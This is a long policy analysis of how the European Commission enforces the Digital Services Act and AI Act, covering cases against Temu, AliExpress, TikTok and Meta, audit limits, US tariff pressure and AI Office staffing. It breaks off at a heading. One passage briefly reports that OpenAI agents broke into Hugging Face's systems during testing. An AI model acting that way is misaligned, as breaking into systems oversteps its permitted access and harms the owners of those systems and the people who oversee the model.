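Precise guidelines best address the problem of companies choosing their own benchmarks, because they give auditors something to measure. But they can strengthen the censorship objection. In its election guidelines, for example, the Commission asks platforms to reduce the prominence of disinformation. The more exactly it defined that task, the closer it would come to deciding which lawful opinions should reach fewer people.

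Guidelines on staffing and design avoid much of this conflict. Requiring a platform to employ enough Latvian-speaking moderators, or to let outsiders test its recommendation system, limits its discretion without favouring any opinion.

Codes raise the same difficulty if leaving one has consequences. X left the disinformation code in May 2023, and by December the Commission was investigating whether the platform did enough to counter disinformation. The House Judiciary Committee calls this retaliation. The timing alone does not prove that, because X's extra duties under the DSA began in August and false posts about the Hamas attack spread widely on the site in October.

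Defenders also point out that companies hold the relevant information. That is a good reason to let companies assess a risk first, but it does little to justify letting them decide how much risk is acceptable. Regulators set minimum capital requirements for banks, for example, even though banks know their own loans best.

The third reply is that fixed rules would soon be out of date. *The Digital Services Act's red line* states that a law based on risk lasts longer but is inevitably vaguer. Few lawmakers in 2022 would have listed chatbots that undress people in photographs, yet the DSA's category of gender-based violence covers them. The AI Act's computing threshold, by contrast, is already under scrutiny, partly because developers can now get more from the same amount of computing. This is a good argument for broad categories of harm but a weaker one for having no limits within them, since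 regulators can update a numerical limit.

### Facts that would favour each objection

Both objections could be true of the same company. Deleting posts usually costs a company less than changing a feed that keeps people watching, so a company with a vague duty may remove too many lawful posts and do too little about its feed.

The clearest support for the censorship objection would be a Commission decision that rejected effective, neutral safeguards because certain lawful opinions had stayed online. The decision to fine X over its badge, advertising archive and data access did not do this. A rise in removals of lawful political posts after the Commission questioned a platform would also support the objection, particularly if many users won their appeals. Comparing platforms that the Commission had questioned with similar ones that it had not would be more useful than comparing Europe with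 the US, because platforms usually apply the same rules in both places.

The objection that companies define their own risks would be stronger if two platforms with similar feeds rated the same risk very differently and the Commission accepted both ratings. It would also be stronger if a platform kept a "low" rating after outside researchers had found serious harm, or if an AI developer relaxed its limits shortly before releasing a model that would have exceeded them. It would be weaker if auditors or the Commission frequently corrected companies' assessments and the companies then made real changes to their products.

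## Does the Commission test what companies report?

Between May and December 2026 the Commission objected to the way four companies had assessed or reduced systemic risk under the DSA. Two cases ended in fines. The others have only reached preliminary findings, which may still change.

| Company | Subject | Date in 2026 | Status | DSA duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | Assessment of illegal products | 28 May | Final, €200 million fine | Article 34 |
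| AliExpress | Assessment of illegal products, and measures against them | 20 July | Final, €550 million fine | Articles 34 and 35 |
| TikTok | Repetitive recommendations in its main feed | 6 November | Preliminary | Articles 34 and 35 |
| Temu | Measures against illegal products | 17 November | Preliminary | Article 35 |
| Meta | Scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | 3 December | Preliminary | Articles 34 and 35 |

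These cases do not show how many reports officials check, because the DSA has no procedure for approving a risk assessment. If the Commission does not react to a report, officials may have tested it and found it sound, or nobody may have read it closely. The cases are more useful for learning what evidence the Commission uses to contradict a company and how long that takes.

### Test purchases on Temu

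Temu is a Chinese-owned marketplace where outside traders sell mostly cheap goods. In its first DSA assessment, in 2024, it had to judge how likely EU customers were to come across illegal products. The Commission concluded that Temu had greatly underestimated this likelihood. In Brussels Signal's *Temu fined €200 million over sale of illegal goods* (2026), Virkkunen says the assessment "lacks specificity" and "is not grounded in solid evidence".

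Most of the reported evidence against Temu came from outside the company. Digital Watch's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under DSA* describes mystery shopping, in which testers buy products as ordinary customers would, and information from customs and market surveillance authorities. The findings included chargers that failed basic safety requirements and baby toys that contained too much of certain chemicals or could choke a child. The authorities found high rates of non-compliance in the categories they tested, according to The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln*. The Commission also sent Temu two requests for information in 2024 and used its interim risk report from 2025.

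Consumer groups had raised the problem before the Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024. BEUC's *Temu sanctioned for not checking risks posed to European consumers* (2026), a statement by the European consumer organisation, lists a complaint from May 2024 and product tests from February 2025. The Commission issued preliminary findings in July 2025.

Test purchases are strong evidence that a site sells illegal goods but weaker evidence of how common those goods are, because testers tend to choose suspicious categories. If 40% of the toys they buy are unsafe but toys make up 2% of a marketplace's sales, unsafe toys would be 0.8% of sales. The Commission did not need an exact rate for the whole site, though, because Article 34 requires Temu to assess the risk. Temu has a record of every sale, so it can do this much better than customs officers who open parcels.

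When it announced the fine, the European Commission (2026) called the failure to carry out a proper risk assessment "a particularly serious infringement". Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks* reports that Temu found the fine disproportionate and replied that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. That reply would be a poor defence to the breach, since a better assessment two years later does not undo a bad one. But it does point to a weakness in the procedure, because by the time the Commission rules on a yearly report, the company has usually written another.

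### AliExpress and the products that stayed on sale

AliExpress, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, had 193 million European users in 2025 and has received the largest DSA fine so far. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, reports three faults in the company's risk assessment. AliExpress overstated how well it detected and removed illegal products, did not properly examine whether it had enough resources to monitor them, and paid too little attention to how its recommendations and advertising tools could make them more visible.

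Investigators found counterfeits, unsafe toys and potentially dangerous cosmetics still available after someone had flagged them. This evidence contradicts the company's claims more directly than a test purchase does, because it suggests that the removal process failed, whereas even a good system may miss a charger that nobody has reported. A handful of examples cannot show how often the process fails.

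AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework". Unlike Temu's fine, AliExpress's also covers inadequate measures against the risk, which may partly explain why it is nearly three times as large. The Commission took into account that DSA enforcement was still at an early stage, so later fines could be higher.

The case also raises doubts about an earlier settlement. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* reports that in June 2025 the Commission accepted binding commitments from AliExpress on matters including transparent advertising and recommendations, and issued its preliminary findings on illegal products the same day. A year later, according to Jahangir, the Commission found that the commitments lacked measurable targets and outside verification.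 If these are the same commitments the Commission made binding, the criticism applies to the Commission as well as to AliExpress.

### What Temu and AliExpress must do now

Temu submitted its action plan in August 2026. ABC Color's *Bruselas acepta el plan de Temu para frenar la venta de productos* (2026) describes what the company promised:

- a risk assessment that fits its own service;
- reliable metrics for whether its measures reduce the spread of illegal products;
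- a study of the limits of its moderation, from automatic detection to manual review;
- an analysis of how its recommendations may amplify illegal items;
- an examination of how sellers manipulate the service, including their use of its promotional features.

All five are promises to analyse the problem, because the Commission had fined Temu for a bad assessment and not for the goods themselves. Temu could carry out the whole plan while unsafe chargers stayed on sale, although the failure should then show up in its own metrics.

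On 24 September the European Board for Digital Services called the measures in Temu's plan "partially adequate" and warned that the plan lacked detail. The Commission accepted the plan unchanged on 26 October but added instructions on how to carry it out. The Board had also thought some of X's proposed measures insufficient, and the Commission accepted them after further clarifications, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The instructions help, but it will be harder to hold Temu to a vague plan than to one with targets.

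Temu has four months, until late February 2027, to carry out the plan. It must also write an interim risk assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026. An outside auditor then examines the measures, and Temu has up to four more months to send the result to the Commission. The first independent opinion on Temu's corrected assessment may therefore arrive around June 2027, at least two and a half years after the faulty one. If the auditor recommends changes, Temu has another month to report on them.

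AliExpress had until 20 October to submit its own plan. The Commission's decision is due by about 20 December on the usual timetable. No outcome was public in early December.

### The second case against Temu

In November, three weeks after accepting the plan, the Commission issued findings on what Temu does about illegal products. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, had described the May decision as closing one of the investigation's four strands, with addictive design, transparent recommendations and researchers' access to data still open. But the November findings also concerned illegal products, so the May decision had settled only the part of that strand about Temu's risk assessment.

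According to Știrile ProTV's *UE acuză Temu că permite vânzarea produselor ilegale și nesigure*, Temu asks traders for safety test reports on only a very small share of products, and often fails to verify the reports it does require. The article also reports that Temu classes toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but does not prioritise them in physical inspections. Its moderators mainly review listing text and compliance with Temu's own terms, and their number has not kept up with the number of listings.

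Temu punishes individual shops, but one trader can run several. A trader who loses one shop for selling dangerous toys can go on selling them in the others.

If the Commission confirms these findings, they will be more damaging to Temu than the May decision, because they would show that Temu correctly rated toys as high-risk but ignored that result by not inspecting them first. Hancock reports in *EU verwarnt Temu erneut wegen des Vertriebs illegaler Produkte* that Temu disagrees with the findings but told Dow Jones it was confident of reaching an agreed solution. That may mean it will offer commitments.

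### TikTok's feed and the "not interested" button

A claim about a recommendation system is harder to test than the safety of a toy, which an official can buy and send to a laboratory. Each user sees a different feed, and the harm may build up over months.

TikTok's "For You" feed picks videos partly based on what a user has watched and liked. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not properly assess how this can lead people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or weight loss. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* lists anxiety, poor body image and worsening eating disorders among the harms that concern the Commission.

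TikTok already had safeguards. It mixed other subjects into the feed and gave users a "not interested" button. The Commission found that the mixing did not reduce repetition enough and that the button might not change the feed, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over what users say they want.

A made-up scoring rule shows how that can happen. Suppose a feed gives 80% of the weight to the share of a video the user is predicted to watch and 20% to the user's stated preferences, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The user has pressed "not interested" on weight-loss videos but tends to watch them to the end, so such a video scores 0.8 (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0). The user has also asked for cooking videos but usually watches only half of each, so a cooking video scores 0.6 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) and ranks below the weight-loss video. If TikTok's feed worked this way, the company could still truthfully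 write in its risk assessment that users have a "not interested" button and that the algorithm takes account of it.

The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, make the controls easier to reach and test the algorithm regularly. Ending the use of viewing time would be a far deeper change than anything in Temu's action plan, because it would alter how TikTok chooses videos for every user.

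The finding about the button is easier to test than the finding about health. Investigators could create accounts, press "not interested" on a hundred weight-loss videos and count how many more appear. Cause and effect are much harder to separate in mental health, because people who are already unwell may look for such videos. But under Article 34, TikTok must assess foreseeable harm, so the Commission need not prove that the feed made a particular teenager ill.

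TikTok rejects the findings as inaccurate and says they misrepresent its platform and safeguards, according to Báo Gia Lai's *EU yêu cầu TikTok điều chỉnh thuật toán*. Outsiders cannot properly judge that reply yet. They could examine the evidence against X only after the full decision was published, and the TikTok case is far from that stage.

TikTok has faced several such objections. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* lists earlier preliminary findings on researchers' access to data (October 2025), addictive design (February 2026) and the protection of minors (July 2026). It lists only one part as closed, on advertising transparency, which TikTok settled with commitments in December 2025.

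### Four Meta reports on the same risk

Meta named the risk of scam advertisements in each of its first four annual reports for Facebook and Instagram, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). The Commission objects that the risk stayed largely the same throughout, and that Meta failed to learn from experience.

Many of the advertisements used AI-generated or altered images of public figures who seemed to have grown rich from an investment. People who clicked usually reached a fraudulent page that could ask for their payment details. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta had not looked closely enough at this tactic or at the likelihood and severity of the harm. The Commission also preliminarily found that Meta had done too little to detect fake accounts that posted scams in bulk, and had not given users adequate tools to report them.

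The Commission estimates that millions of scam advertisements were viewed billions of times in the EU. Its findings are based partly on Meta's own answers to requests for information and on complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. BEUC says in *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* that it also supplied evidence and asked the Commission to speed up the case.

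Meta's spokesman answered that the company had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. But Meta removed the other 8%, almost 13 million advertisements, only after a report. The percentage also leaves out every scam that Meta never removed. If there were another 40 million of those, Meta would have caught only about 74% of all scam advertisements before a report. A more useful figure would be the share of all advertising views in the EU that went to scams, measured the same way each year.

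Scammers adapt, so a company may have to improve its defences every year just to keep the risk from rising. An unchanged risk therefore does not by itself prove that Meta neglected it. But if Meta did improve its defences, the reports should describe how both they and the scammers' methods changed, and the Commission complains that Meta did not adapt its measures against fake accounts.

Calea Europeană's *Comisia Europeană constată cu titlu preliminar că Meta a încălcat Actul* lists changes Meta would have to make, including verifying who pays for an advertisement, letting users report many suspected scams at once, and sharing warnings with banks. Meta would also have to train its human reviewers properly and use the best available evidence about scammers' tactics in its assessments. Verification would probably help most against accounts that post in bulk, because a scammer who can open a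 thousand accounts for almost nothing would have to find an identity for each one.

### How much the delay matters

Facebook and Instagram were among the first platforms the Commission designated, so Meta's four reports run from 2023 to 2026. The Commission had only the first report when it opened its case in April 2024. Meta wrote three more before the Commission set out its objections to how Meta handled scams, about 31 months after opening the case.

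After opening proceedings against Temu, the Commission took about 19 months to fine it over its risk assessment and about 25 months to reach preliminary findings on its safeguards. The fine came faster than the decision on X, which took almost two years.

There are good reasons for some of the delay. The law was new, companies have a right to see the file and reply, and the Commission needs more than one report to show that a company has failed to learn. But Meta's second report would already have shown whether anything had changed since the first. The third and fourth strengthened the case, but users were losing money in the meantime.

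Infokava cites an estimate by Virkkunen that Europeans lose more than €4 billion a year to online financial scams, but does not give the share that starts on Meta's platforms. If it were a tenth, and better safeguards would have prevented a quarter of those losses, each year of delay would have cost users €100 million. Both fractions are assumptions, but the calculation shows why the timing of an objection can matter as much as the size of the fine.

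In urgent cases, the Commission could order interim measures. It could also comment publicly on weak assessments without opening a case. A company might ignore such comments, but the next year's auditor and outside researchers would know what to look for.

### What the auditors examine

The evidence reported in the five cases above comes from shoppers, customs officers, consumer groups, national coordinators and the Commission's own questions, not from the yearly audits. Those audits should reduce the need for long investigations, since an outside firm sees the company's systems every year.

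*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) suggests why. It compares how auditors checked three sets of rules in the first audit reports for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published at the end of 2024: users' options for controlling recommendations, the ban on profiling-based advertising to minors, and the ban on advertising based on sensitive personal data. The methods differed significantly between audits, even for the same duty, and the auditors often lacked technical depth when assessing AI systems.

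The audit firms used an international standard from financial auditing. Under it, an auditor reads policies and samples of code, interviews managers, watches or repeats a procedure, and asks third parties for confirmation. This works well for a payment approval process, which will probably run tomorrow as it did today. But a recommendation system responds to each user and keeps changing, so an auditor can learn little from a correct policy document about what a 15-year-old will see next week.

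Auditors may also rely on false information. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only whether TikTok gave users an explanation would have counted this as compliance.

One proposed method is "algorithmic auditing", in which testers simulate users and record how the system responds. To check the ban on profiling minors, for instance, an auditor could create accounts for invented 15-year-olds with different interests. If the ones who watched football videos then received more football advertisements than the others, that would suggest the platform was profiling them. But small choices, such as how long each test session lasts, can change the result, and artificial accounts may not behave like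 real teenagers.

The study covers only four services in the first year of auditing, and the three sets of rules do not include the systemic-risk duties in Articles 34 and 35. Those duties are probably harder to audit, because a risk assessment can be more or less thorough, whereas a platform either shows minors profiled advertisements or does not. The Commission's rules for auditors help little, because they require evidence to be relevant, sufficient and reliable but set no threshold for any of these.

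Solarova and colleagues also discuss "audit capture", the danger that an audit firm goes easy on a platform that pays it. Rotating auditors or publicly funded audit bodies could reduce this danger, but even an independent auditor would miss what the algorithm does if they only read policy documents.

### What outsiders find in the reports

The European Board for Digital Services published its second yearly report on systemic risks under the DSA on 1 July 2026. The report named illegal products on marketplaces as one of the most persistent risks, and described sellers who alter a listing or return under a new name after a platform removes their goods. The same problem came up in the AliExpress investigation. According to Jahangir, the Board also found that outsiders consistently identified risks that the platforms' own assessments had missed.

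That last finding is credible because the Board consists of national regulators, who have access to unredacted reports through their coordinators' offices or the Commission. It also matches individual cases, such as BEUC's complaint about Temu two years before the fine and Vergnolle's observation that X's risk reports never mentioned Grok. But such comparisons favour outsiders, because a platform must cover every risk on the DSA's list while a consumer group can concentrate on the one it knows best, and because nobody counts the outsiders' warnings that turned out to be wrong.

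CFG summarises two studies that tried to measure whether platforms had changed since the DSA. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence used AI models to classify 2023 and 2024 posts from Polish and Lithuanian Facebook accounts, and found no overall decline in harmful content. This finding is only modest evidence against the law, since harmful posts might have increased without it. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network that studies disinformation, examined how platforms followed the voluntary disinformation code. It found stronger systems at Google and TikTok than at Meta and Microsoft, which lagged in transparency and in measuring their own impact.

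TikTok's conduct in Romania suggests that official pressure can work. After the country annulled its 2024 presidential election over manipulation on the platform, the Commission opened an investigation. TikTok then improved its labelling of political content and added 120 specialists in manipulation, as the Commission later confirmed. Public anger in Romania was also intense, so it is hard to say how much of the change the investigation caused.

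The evidence so far indicates that the Commission tests companies' assessments when it has opened a case. In the two marketplace cases, it found clear physical evidence that the assessments were wrong. However, it acts late and often relies on other people to notice the problem first. There is much less evidence that officials or auditors routinely test reports that nobody has complained about.

### No public test of an AI model yet

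In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. The Commission's powers over model providers did not begin until 2 August.

On 30 July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a complaint from the Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, that Europe's response had been "silence". It also quoted a Commission official who said that the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The formal requests for information followed on 24 August, and by October the AI Office had reportedly judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient.

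That is the closest the Commission has come to rejecting an AI developer's account of its own risks. In early December there was still no public sign of a model evaluation or of formal proceedings over the incident, although the Commission could be conducting an evaluation without outsiders knowing.

A request for information gets a company to explain in more detail how it protects its models, but it does not test the company's claims as buying a charger does. Someone outside the company then has to check the explanation against the model or its safeguards. For Temu, customs officers and consumer groups had done much of the checking before the Commission decided anything. Hardly anyone outside an AI developer can examine an unreleased model, so the Commission will have to do more of the testing itself or appoint experts to do it.

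Before the Commission's powers took effect, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those organisations, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She suggested starting with cyber risks, but did not want the office to wait for an incident before looking at biological weapons or loss of control.

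Touzet's six months end in early February 2027, so it is too soon to call the response a failure. But the pace of the DSA cases would be too slow for AI models. If the Commission had opened a case in August 2026 and taken as long as it did to fine Temu for its assessment, it would finish in March 2028. By then, OpenAI would very likely have replaced the models involved several times.

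## Do political pressure and staffing change what is enforced?

The Commission took nearly two years to fine X for breaches it called "self-explanatory". For the second of those years, the EU was in a trade dispute with the United States, whose government sees EU digital rules as a trade barrier. The Commission was also still building its enforcement teams during the first cases. The dispute or the staffing may have slowed the case against X, but a first case under a new law may also need that long.

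### Tariff threats beside enforcement dates

| Date | US pressure and trade | EU enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | A trade deal caps US tariffs on most EU goods at 15% | Press reports a stall in the X case; AI Act duties for model providers begin, without fines |
| October 2025 | US renews demands for concessions on digital rules | Preliminary DSA findings against Meta and TikTok |
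| 5 December 2025 | | Commission fines X €120 million |
| February 2026 | US Supreme Court strikes down many of Trump's tariffs | Preliminary findings on TikTok's addictive design |
| May–June 2026 | Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes (June) | Commission fines Temu €200 million (28 May) |
| 20–24 July 2026 | US lawmakers request a trade probe (21 July); Trump threatens tariffs over the Google fine (24 July) | Commission fines AliExpress €550 million (20 July) and Google €890 million under the DMA (23 July) |
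| August 2026 | | AI Act powers begin (2 August); first requests to model providers (24 August); ChatGPT designation (31 August) |
| November–December 2026 | US proposes new tariffs on EU goods (25 November) | Preliminary findings against TikTok, Temu and Meta |

Much of the 2025 chronology comes from *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment* (Jóźwiak, 2025), published nine days before the X fine. The joint statement on the trade deal contained a vague promise to "address unjustified digital trade barriers" but did not mention the DSA. The Commission repeatedly denied that the DSA was a bargaining chip.

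The Commission announced the X fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon and held a briefing five days later. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, contrasts this with earlier antitrust fines on Google, which the EU presented as victories. When asked whether X had paid, the Commission would say only that the company was "cooperating". Alaphilippe works for EU DisinfoLab, a group that wants firmer enforcement, but his description fits an interview in which Virkkunen said the Commission should not be "provocative" towards the US. Announcing a fine quietly may make it less of a warning to other companies.

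The Google fine, imposed for favouring the company's own services in search results and restricting app developers, drew a much angrier response from Washington. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, immediately called it a "real risk" to stable trade. The next day, according to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay ‘very big price’ for Google fine*, Trump promised a "substantial TARIFF" and an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows the US to retaliate against foreign practices it considers unfair. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US lawmakers had asked him to open such an investigation into both the DSA and the DMA two days before the fine.

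Trump's complaint did not distinguish between EU laws. He also claimed that Apple had received $15 billion in EU fines, Meta $3 billion and Amazon $2.5 billion. MyJoyOnline's *Trump vows to investigate EU over fining of US tech companies* could not establish where these figures came from and noted that Amazon appears to have avoided major Commission fines. A carefully reasoned DSA decision could therefore provoke retaliation because of grievances about other cases.

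Public reports up to early December mention no tariff imposed specifically for the Google fine. Mason noted in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months. The tariffs the US proposed in November are based on an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity and would be up to 15% for the EU, in line with the 2025 deal.

However, National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* reports that the US also proposed an alternative rate of 20% for the EU, which would apply if consultations or existing commitments prove unsatisfactory. Washington could argue that the promise on digital trade barriers is one of those commitments. The Commission expects the 15% cap to hold (Frankl 2026, *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*). Hearings begin on 25 January 2027, so the Commission will make any DSA decision that winter while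 the tariff threat is unresolved.

### Whether pressure delayed or softened decisions

Trade concerns can enter into DSA decisions. Harfst, Mast and Schulz explain on Verfassungsblog that important or politically sensitive decisions go to all the commissioners, including those responsible for trade. They also quote a press report that the Commission was weighing "the risks of further antagonizing Mr. Trump" when it considered the size of X's fine.

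The timing of the cases is some evidence of a delay. The Commission opened its case against AliExpress in March 2024, and the other dates are in the earlier accounts of each case.

| Case | Opening to preliminary findings | Preliminary findings to fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 months | 17 months | 24 months |
| Temu, risk assessment | 9 months | 10 months | 19 months |
| AliExpress, illegal products | 15 months | 13 months | 28 months |
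| Meta, scam advertisements | 31 months | No decision yet | |

The Commission's case against X began faster than any other but was the slowest to finish. X replied to the preliminary findings in September 2024. Trump won the US election in November, and X's owner, Elon Musk, then joined his administration. In April 2025, anonymous sources expected the Commission to fine X that summer. The Commission issued the fine in December, after the EU-US trade deal.

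Ordinary legal work may explain part of the delay. The Commission was still requesting information from X in mid-2025, and it had to assess X's new banner about the blue checkmark as another remedy. It also had to justify holding Musk personally liable, with no earlier DSA decision to rely on. I think political caution probably delayed the case by some months, but the dates alone are not enough to distinguish that delay from the time the legal work took.

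Evidence that pressure reduced X's €120 million fine is weaker. An EU official put the Google fines at 0.22% of the company's annual worldwide revenue, according to The AZB's *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google antitrust fine*. The DMA's ceiling is 10%, about 45 times as high. X Holdings would need a turnover of about €55 billion for its fine to be an equally small share, which is implausible for the former Twitter. X's fine was therefore almost certainly heavier than Google's relative to turnover.

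AliExpress's fine was larger than X's per European user, at about €2.85 compared with between €1.10 and €1.28. But it may well have been a smaller share of turnover, because AliExpress belongs to Alibaba, a much larger group than X. AliExpress had also breached different duties. The Commission published no calculation for X's fine, so outsiders cannot tell whether it reduced the fine from a larger figure for political reasons.

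The Commission has kept acting against American companies since Trump's July threat. It sent formal questions to AI developers a month later, designated ChatGPT a week after that, and accused Meta over scam advertisements eight days after the US proposed its November tariffs. The Meta case could become a better test than the X case of whether political pressure changes enforcement. Meta had more than $200 billion in revenue in 2025, according to WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, so a maximum fine would exceed $12 billion.

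### How much complexity explains

Jóźwiak notes that a DSA case about systemic risk needs evidence strong enough to survive a court challenge, and that the Commission had to build its enforcement capacity almost from scratch. All the DSA cases have been quick compared with the Commission's Google Shopping competition case, which took nearly seven years to reach a decision.

By late November 2025 the Commission had designated 25 services, sent more than 70 requests for information and opened 14 proceedings, all concerning possible breaches of the duties to manage systemic risk. Only the AliExpress and Temu cases had produced preliminary findings on those duties. Jóźwiak attributes this to caution. Consumer protection has detailed rules that officials can check a product against, while rights such as human dignity require much more interpretation.

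Difficulty explains the order of the cases better than it explains how long X's case took. The Commission finished with X's blue checkmark before Temu's risk assessment, as it should have if difficulty were the main reason for delay, but the second stage took seven months longer for X than for Temu. The decision on X was the first, and its novelty may account for some of that gap.

The later cases fit the complexity explanation quite well. More difficult findings about TikTok's feed and Meta's scam advertisements came in late 2026, once the Commission had more annual reports and more experience. The timing of the accusation against Meta also suggests that fear of the US did not determine what the Commission investigated.

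Slow cases also weaken audits of platforms. Jóźwiak reports that auditors often cited the Commission's ongoing investigations as a reason not to assess the platforms' most contentious duties. While a case is open, the conduct under investigation can therefore go without either a Commission decision or a proper audit.

### The move towards Chinese marketplaces

The third explanation is that the Commission turned to companies it could fine without angering Washington. Temu and AliExpress account for €750 million of the €870 million in DSA fines. The Commission is also investigating Shein, another Chinese-founded shopping platform. Jahangir describes a broader shift in enforcement from social media to marketplaces.

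Of the 14 proceedings Jóźwiak counted, eight concerned social media and two concerned marketplaces. Both marketplace cases have led to fines, compared with one of the social media cases.

But the Commission opened both marketplace cases before Trump won the 2024 election. US pressure might have affected which cases it finished first, but it cannot explain why the Commission opened these two. Unsafe toys are much easier to test than a feed, so they would probably have been an attractive early target under any US president.

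The Commission has issued several sets of preliminary findings against TikTok, which also has a Chinese owner, but has not fined it under the DSA. This suggests that the type of evidence matters more than the company's nationality. The Commission has also accepted binding commitments from TikTok and AliExpress, and, according to Infokava, from Meta in the same week as the scam findings, so it has not reserved lenient settlements for American firms.

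These explanations can all be partly true. A commissioner worried about tariffs may readily approve a strong case against Temu and ask for another legal review of the one against X, without telling anyone to drop a case.

### What would show deliberate inaction

When the Commission delays a decision or never opens a case, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the cause is weak evidence, a shortage of staff or a political order. The DSA sets no deadline for a decision, and outsiders do not see a draft that a commissioner has refused to sign. If the Commission never opens a case, they may also have nothing to compare with its treatment of other companies.

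Internal records could separate them. The most useful would be:

- a dated draft decision that investigators and lawyers considered ready, together with messages asking them to wait for trade talks;
- successive drafts in which the proposed fine fell without any new evidence or legal argument;
- comments from the trade department on a DSA draft, and the changes that followed;
- a log showing long periods in which nobody worked on a case that had enough staff.

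A record of lawyers sending back a draft because of gaps in the evidence would support the complexity explanation. The reported delay to Google's competition fine in early 2026 makes similar delays under the DSA more believable, but it does not prove that one occurred in the X case.

Politics can also make an official too eager to enforce, as Breton's letter to Musk showed. Anyone looking for political influence therefore has to examine cases opened for publicity as well as cases that stall.

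### What the 36-person unit covers

On 28 July 2026, five days before the AI Act powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that would use them had 36 people. This figure excludes the rest of the AI Office and others who enforce the rules on AI models.

tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays reporting by Politico, identifies the unit as A3, the AI Office's safety unit, and gives it 37 staff. A second unit handles regulation and compliance. The published figures differ slightly:

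| Part of the AI Office | Staff in mid-2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety unit | 36, 37, 38 or "over 40" | Stan; tportal; Soares; Virkkunen |
| Regulation and compliance unit | 34 | Soares |
| Both enforcement units | 71 | Politis |
| Whole AI Office, six units | About 145 | Soares |

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the total for both units. Virkkunen gave her higher figure in the parliamentary reply reported by Agence Europe, and said that most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Small differences are normal as people join and leave, and they hardly affect the overall assessment.

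Counting only the 36 understates the number of people available for enforcement, which also includes checking copyright policies and training-data summaries. But the figure is a reasonable guide to how many people can examine the most dangerous capabilities. If half of the 36 can test models and each evaluation takes six people three months, the unit could finish 12 evaluations a year, provided the testers did nothing else. They would also have to read model reports, follow up incidents and assess the answers to the August requests.

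The unit has had trouble recruiting. According to tportal, it had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, the period in which experts drafted the Code of Practice. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse to the post, an experienced official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* attributes slow hiring largely to EU pay scales, which compete poorly with private AI salaries.

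More staff may arrive in 2027. Soares found that the Commission had only proposed 38 more posts for the office and that they depended on the 2027 budget, although Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the expansion was already under way. Politis's forecast supports Soares, with about 40 positions expected across the two units during 2027, bringing them to around 111 people. A report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 for general-purpose AI by 2030. Some of the new staff may have to supervise the AI systems that the omnibus added, so the number working on models could rise by less than the total increase.

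### Staff on DSA cases and outside help

The size of the DSA team is harder to establish. Zenner and Koomen expected about 350 people to move from the Commission's enforcement teams to their proposed agency. If 71 of them are in the AI Office and 80 fill the posts planned for the DMA, about 200 are left for the DSA. This estimate is rough because it relies on planned posts, and most of the DMA posts were empty in 2025. But a DSA team of 200 would be about as large as the agency Bruegel proposes, so the team may lack skills more than staff.

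The AI safety unit, which covers the world's most advanced models, had 36 staff when its powers began. Ireland's coordinator had 45 staff in early 2025, and the UK competition authority's group of data and AI experts had almost 50 in 2022. Neither does the same job as the AI Office, but the comparison makes the safety unit seem small for its task.

The Commission can supplement its enforcement staff with other experts. On DSA cases it can call on its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose experts are most useful in cases about recommendation systems. The reported evidence against Temu and AliExpress came mainly from product checks, so those fines are a poor test of whether the centre has enough capacity to assess a feed like TikTok's. On AI models the Commission can appoint paid evaluators and consult the scientific panel. Politis reports that the panel has 60 independent experts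 and had recently held its first meeting as of the end of July. Its members advise the AI Office and do not add to its number of investigators.

### Early use of the AI powers or more dialogue

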